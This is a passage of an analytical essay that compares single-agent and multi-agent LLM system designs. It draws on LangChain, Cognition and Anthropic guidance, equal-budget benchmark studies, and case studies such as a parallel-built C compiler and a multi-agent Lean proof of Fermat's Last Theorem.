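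LangChain is now more cautious about using several agents than it was in June 2025. In its January 2026 guide, Runkle advises developers to start with a single agent and good instructions, add tools before adding agents, and divide the work only when they reach clear limits. This can happen when specialised knowledge no longer fits comfortably in one prompt, or when separate teams each need to maintain their own part of the system. Runkle cites Anthropic's 90.2% figure as evidence that multi-agent systems help in these situations, and does not mention LangChain's own benchmark.

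Runkle also discusses skills, which are packages of instructions that a single agent loads when it needs them. At the start, the agent sees only their names and descriptions. In the coffee-buying task, skills need as few calls as a swarm, 3 for the first request and 2 for the second. Their weakness is that loaded instructions stay in the conversation. In the comparison of three programming languages, each call after loading processes all 6,000 tokens of documentation, whereas each subagent processes only the 2,000 tokens for its own language.

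Runkle concludes that subagents process 67% fewer tokens overall than skills in this example, but the guide's totals are about 9,000 tokens for subagents and 15,000 for skills, a reduction of 40%. The higher figure may come from comparing the 2,000 tokens of documentation in one subagent's context with the 6,000 in the single agent's. LangChain's documentation still included the 67% claim next to the same totals in mid-November 2026. The 40% figure is the better one for a developer choosing between the two designs, but the number of model calls also matters, since subagents need 5 for this request and the single agent with skills needs 3.

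## Where the positions part, and what later evidence shows

Chase's rule explains much of the difference between Cognition's advice and Anthropic's, but it does not settle every disagreement. Anthropic did not compare its team of agents with a single agent on the same token budget. Yan thought parallel agents were fragile but expected better models to change that. Since then, researchers have run comparisons at equal budgets, Cognition has revised its advice, and Anthropic has had as many as 1,000 agents write parts of the same work.

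### More agents or more tokens

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) tested whether dividing a problem among agents helps when the agents get no extra tokens in total. They gave a single agent and five multi-agent designs the same limit on thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers. Each question required several linked facts. Such a question might ask for the population of the birthplace of the founder of the company that built a certain bridge.

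In the main multi-agent design, a planner broke the question into ordered steps, workers took the steps in turn with equal shares of the budget, and a final agent combined the results. In the other designs, workers solved separate parts in parallel, took different roles such as solver and sceptic, debated one another, or answered independently before a judge chose an answer. The table gives the average share of correct answers across four models and two sets of questions.

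| Design | 100 thinking tokens | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 29.0% | 41.8% | 42.6% |
| Steps in sequence | 36.4% | 37.9% | 38.7% |
| Parts in parallel | 32.2% | 36.9% | 39.9% |
| Different roles | 36.3% | 38.1% | 42.3% |
| Debate | 37.0% | 38.8% | 42.0% |
| Independent answers and a judge | 28.0% | 33.3% | 42.0% |

At 1,000 tokens, the single agent led all five multi-agent designs by at least three percentage points. At 10,000, three of them had almost caught up. Tran and Kiela discount the results at 100 tokens because no system could do useful reasoning on so few. With some models, a multi-agent design sometimes did better. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5,000 tokens, the debate design answered 47.0% of the harder set of questions correctly, compared with 41.9% for the single agent. The single agent's score rose to 45.5% when it was told to consider ambiguities first.

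The systems had equal token limits but often used different amounts. On the harder set, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and a limit of 1,000 tokens, the single agent's recorded reasoning averaged about 260 tokens per question and the sequential team's about 530. The single agent still answered more questions correctly, 33.1% against 28.7%.

Tran and Kiela explain the result with the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in the single agent's context, and M the messages that agents derive from C and pass to one another. By the theorem, I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M), where I(Y;C) is the amount of information C gives about Y, and likewise for M. Summarising or rewording C can lose information about the answer but cannot add any, so a perfect reader of C would do at least as well as a perfect reader of M. The inequality formalises Yan's worry about the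 game of telephone.

Real models do not use their context perfectly, and Tran and Kiela tested what happens when the context gets harder to use. When they replaced 30% of its tokens with random ones, the single agent was still ahead of the sequential team, but at 70% the team was clearly better. Adding irrelevant sentences on the same topic, which is closer to what happens when an agent's context window fills with search results, narrowed the single agent's lead but did not eliminate it.

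These tasks have little in common with Anthropic's long searches. The models answered without searching the web and with at most 10,000 thinking tokens, while Anthropic's lead agent could fill a 200,000-token context window. Little of the work could be done in parallel because the facts were linked. More importantly, the theorem covers only messages derived from what the single agent already has. Anthropic's subagents read web pages that the lead agent has never seen, so their reports can add information.

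The study is therefore good evidence that splitting up a chain of reasoning does not improve it, and that a fair test has to count tokens. It does not contradict Anthropic, which had attributed most of its agent team's advantage to token use. No one has yet tested whether a single agent could use Anthropic's larger token budget as well as a team does by compressing its history, as Yan proposed.

### Whether the structure of the task decides

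*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the work agents do in practice. The study, expanded in 2026, covers 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every design had the same tools and instructions and a matched overall computing budget.

The study compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In the independent design, agents worked alone and the system joined their outputs without comparing them. In the centralised design, a coordinator assigned the work and checked the results, much as a supervisor does. In the decentralised design, agents debated until they agreed, and the hybrid design combined a coordinator with some direct exchange between agents. The changes in the table are relative to the single agent's score, so a rise from 34.9% to 63.1% on financial analysis is listed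 as an 80.8% gain.

| Benchmark | Single agent's score | Change with a coordinator | Best change with any team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | +80.8% | +80.8% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks (Workbench) | 62.9% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | −3.1% | −2.1% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
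| Crafting in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | −50.3% | −39.1% |

The agents' records help explain the two extremes. In financial analysis, one agent could study news and regulation, another the company's filings and a third its operations, and the coordinator combined their findings. To craft a wall in the game Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe and placed the blocks. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although looking up the recipe was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent's work was necessary. The independent design did worst on this benchmark, scoring 70% below the single agent.

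These results fit the rule about dependence better than Chase's rule about reading and writing. Web research is almost all reading, yet teams with a coordinator barely outperformed one agent, and independent agents did 35% worse. Fixing software involves much more writing, yet coordinated teams did only slightly worse than one agent. The financial gain fits both rules, since the work is mostly reading and divides well.

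The evidence for the dependence explanation is limited, though. Kim and colleagues used only 20 software tasks per combination, so those results are typically uncertain by 20 percentage points either way. They also explained the contrast between finance and Minecraft after seeing the results. Their measure of complexity, meant to capture how much steps depend on one another, gave the two benchmarks almost the same score, 0.407 and 0.419. A stronger test would have people rate how well each task can be divided before any agent attempts it.

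The web research result is also the closest to an equal-budget test of Anthropic's claim, and the best team gained 9.2%, far below Anthropic's 90.2%. But Kim and colleagues report an average of only 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, so their teams had little chance to benefit from extra context windows. It is also unclear how closely they matched actual token use between single agents and teams. The single agent and the centralised team succeeded about equally often overall, but the single agent had roughly three times as many successes per thousand tokens. If the team did use three times as many tokens, some of its gain in finance may have come from the extra tokens.

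The study puts the spread of errors at 17.2 times the single agent's level for independent agents and 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. These figures are estimates, based on the agents' records, of the extra work that coordination failures cause, not counts of wrong answers. Across the six benchmarks, the single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks, independent agents on 63.0% and centralised teams, which have a coordinator, on 53.7%. A coordinator thus prevented most of the extra failures seen with independent agents but did not, on average, make a team more reliable than one agent. Anthropic's lead agent and LangChain's supervisor are both coordinators of this type, so the 17.2 figure does not apply to their systems.

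Kim and colleagues suggest that adding agents stops improving results once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of a benchmark's tasks. Developers have reason to doubt that threshold, because debate between agents still helped slightly on office tasks, where a single agent scored well above it, and a coordinator made results much worse on command-line tasks, where a single agent scored below it. The statistical term behind the threshold was also no longer significant when the researchers allowed for having only six benchmarks. Their model did pick the best design for 87% of the combinations they held back, but those came from the same six benchmarks.

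### What Cognition changed its mind about

Yan returned to the subject on 22 April 2026 with *Multi-Agents: What's Actually Working*. In his summary on Cognition's blog, he writes that a narrower class of system now works, in which "agents contribute intelligence while writes stay single-threaded". In these systems, several agents may read, advise and criticise, but only one changes the code.

ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) describes the post's examples in detail. In the most successful one, Devin writes a pull request (a proposed set of changes to a program), and a separate agent called Devin Review checks it. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs per pull request, and about 58% of them are severe, such as logic errors or security holes. Devin then uses the user's instructions to decide which of the reported bugs to act on, and the two agents may repeat the cycle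 several times.

The reviewer deliberately starts without the writer's history, which departs from Yan's 2025 principle that agents should share full traces. Cognition says a reviewer that starts with only the changes, and looks up whatever else it needs, can concentrate on them and question what the writer took for granted. The figures show that the review is useful, but ZenML gives no rate of false alarms and no comparison with Devin reviewing its own work in the original context, so it is hard to tell how much the fresh context contributes.

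Cognition had less success with a small, fast model that could call on a larger one for help. Its own SWE-1.5 model was poor at identifying when it needed help and what to request. The arrangement worked better with two strong models from different companies, where each could handle the parts it was better at.

Cognition also lets a manager Devin divide a large job, such as a feature that needs ten pull requests, among several child Devins. The children work at the same time, each in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from the others. This partly conflicts with the rule about single-threaded writing, because several agents are writing code at once. The rule seems to hold within each piece of the job but not across the whole job, with the manager responsible for keeping the pieces compatible. Cognition still regards handling a discovery by one child that should change the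 others' work as an unsolved problem.

Yan dropped the general warning against multi-agent systems but kept much of the reasoning behind it. Cognition still rejects loose groups of agents that negotiate among themselves, calling them "mostly a distraction".

### When many agents write at once

Two months earlier, Anthropic had tried something much closer to what Yan warned against. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that worked on the same code without a coordinator. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, for just under $20,000, they wrote a 100,000-line C compiler, which translates C programs into instructions a processor can run. The compiler can build the core of the Linux operating system for three types of processor, and it passes 99% of most compiler test suites.

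The agents avoided duplicating work by claiming tasks. Before starting, an agent added a small text file naming its task to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git, the version-control software that stored the project, forced the second to choose another. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code, merged in the other agents' changes when it finished, and uploaded the result. Edits often conflicted, but the agents could usually resolve the conflicts themselves.

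Version control detects edits to the same lines, but not separate changes that break each other. Carlini relied on tests to catch those. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so he set up a system that ran the tests automatically on new changes and enforced the results more strictly.

The division of labour broke down when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel. Until then, hundreds of failing tests had given each agent a different problem. Now every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents made no more progress than one. Carlini then had GCC, an established compiler, build most of the files, chosen at random, and the new compiler build the rest. A failure now pointed to a bug in that smaller group of files, so agents could work on different bugs again. The agents' tasks had become less dependent on one another, while the models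 had not improved.

The project shows that parallel writing can succeed on a large program, which is more than Yan expected in 2025. Unlike the Flappy Bird example, it had the advantage of working with a language that was already defined, C, and tests that can show whether a compiler handles a program correctly. No test can determine whether a pixelated bird belongs on a painted background. The results were weaker where tests gave less guidance. The agents often rewrote functions that already existed, so Carlini assigned one agent to merge the duplicates. The compiled programs ran less efficiently than those GCC produced even with its optimisations turned off. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler tools, called the result a "competent textbook implementation" in a review that Willison quotes.

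Better models also mattered. Carlini had set earlier Claude models the same challenge, and Claude Opus 4.5's compiler could pass large test suites but could not compile any large real program, while Claude Opus 4.6's could. But Carlini did not give a single agent the same budget, so the project does not show whether using 16 agents produced a better compiler or only finished it sooner.

More agents also use more tokens. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that, in teams building web applications, token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents. Beyond that, both per-agent and total use rose. The best team size for quality may be different.

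Much larger teams of agents have succeeded in mathematical proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026) presented the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Dozens of agents wrote 13 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in 11 days. They used a platform called Prove2Me, which arranges the statements in a tree and tracks which depend on which (DAPLab, 2026).

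Anthropic kept the theorem statements and their proofs in separate files. This removes most of the danger of conflicting decisions, because an agent that uses a theorem needs only its statement, not its proof. Agents' results fit together even if they use completely different methods, and Lean rejects any proof that is wrong.

Two months later, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) described how 1,000 agents reproduced a formal proof of the theorem using general tools and a shared database. *1 000 agents IA et 30 heures pour vérifier un théorème* (Imperatrice, 2026) reports that one agent led the other 999 and that they took 30 hours. That is almost nine times faster than in September, but the model, the tools and the size of the team had all changed.

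### How much work divides this well

Compilers and proofs are unusually easy to check, so the practical importance of these cases depends on how much other work can be divided. In *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, takes the optimistic view that most economically relevant tasks can be split into parts that need little shared context. It cites Anthropic's figures on speed and token use to argue that the benefits of parallel work will grow as tasks get longer.

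Epoch AI acknowledges that the share of such tasks is an open problem and offers no estimate. The results from Kim and colleagues are not encouraging, as only one of their six benchmarks showed a large gain and the average change across all teams and benchmarks was −0.3%. Six benchmarks are a poor sample of the economy, though, and the agents had small budgets and no special training in teamwork. Epoch AI expects developers to train models to coordinate, which would replace fixed roles and detailed instructions. Cognition reached a similar conclusion about its own models after better instructions failed to make SWE-1.5 ask for help at the right time.

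Anthropic has been more cautious in its advice to developers than in its demonstrations. In January 2026 it warned that teams had spent months on elaborate multi-agent designs, only to find that better instructions for a single agent worked equally well (quoted in panicdev, 2026, *Claude 블로그 되짚어보기 #77*). According to the same guidance, several agents typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as one agent on equivalent tasks (reported in Coleman, 2026, *Anthropic Shares Multi-Agent AI Framework for Developers*).

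For developers who need several agents, Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (April 2026) recommends starting with a lead agent and subagents. Its example is Claude Code, whose main agent still does the writing but now keeps working while its subagents search. The article recommends teams of long-running parallel workers only for independent jobs, such as moving separate services to a new software framework, and warns that workers sharing the same code may make incompatible changes. It also advises dividing work by the context each agent needs rather than by the type of work it does. This version of the dependence rule would keep two closely connected pieces of writing with one agent.

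In October, Anthropic went further and told developers that they could improve quality and reduce cost and delay by using fewer subagents and giving the main agent information and tools as it needs them. Eighteen days later, it published the account of the 1,000-agent proof. That result is compatible with the advice because a proof with thousands of separately checkable theorems gives a large team of agents far more independent work than a typical customer request does.
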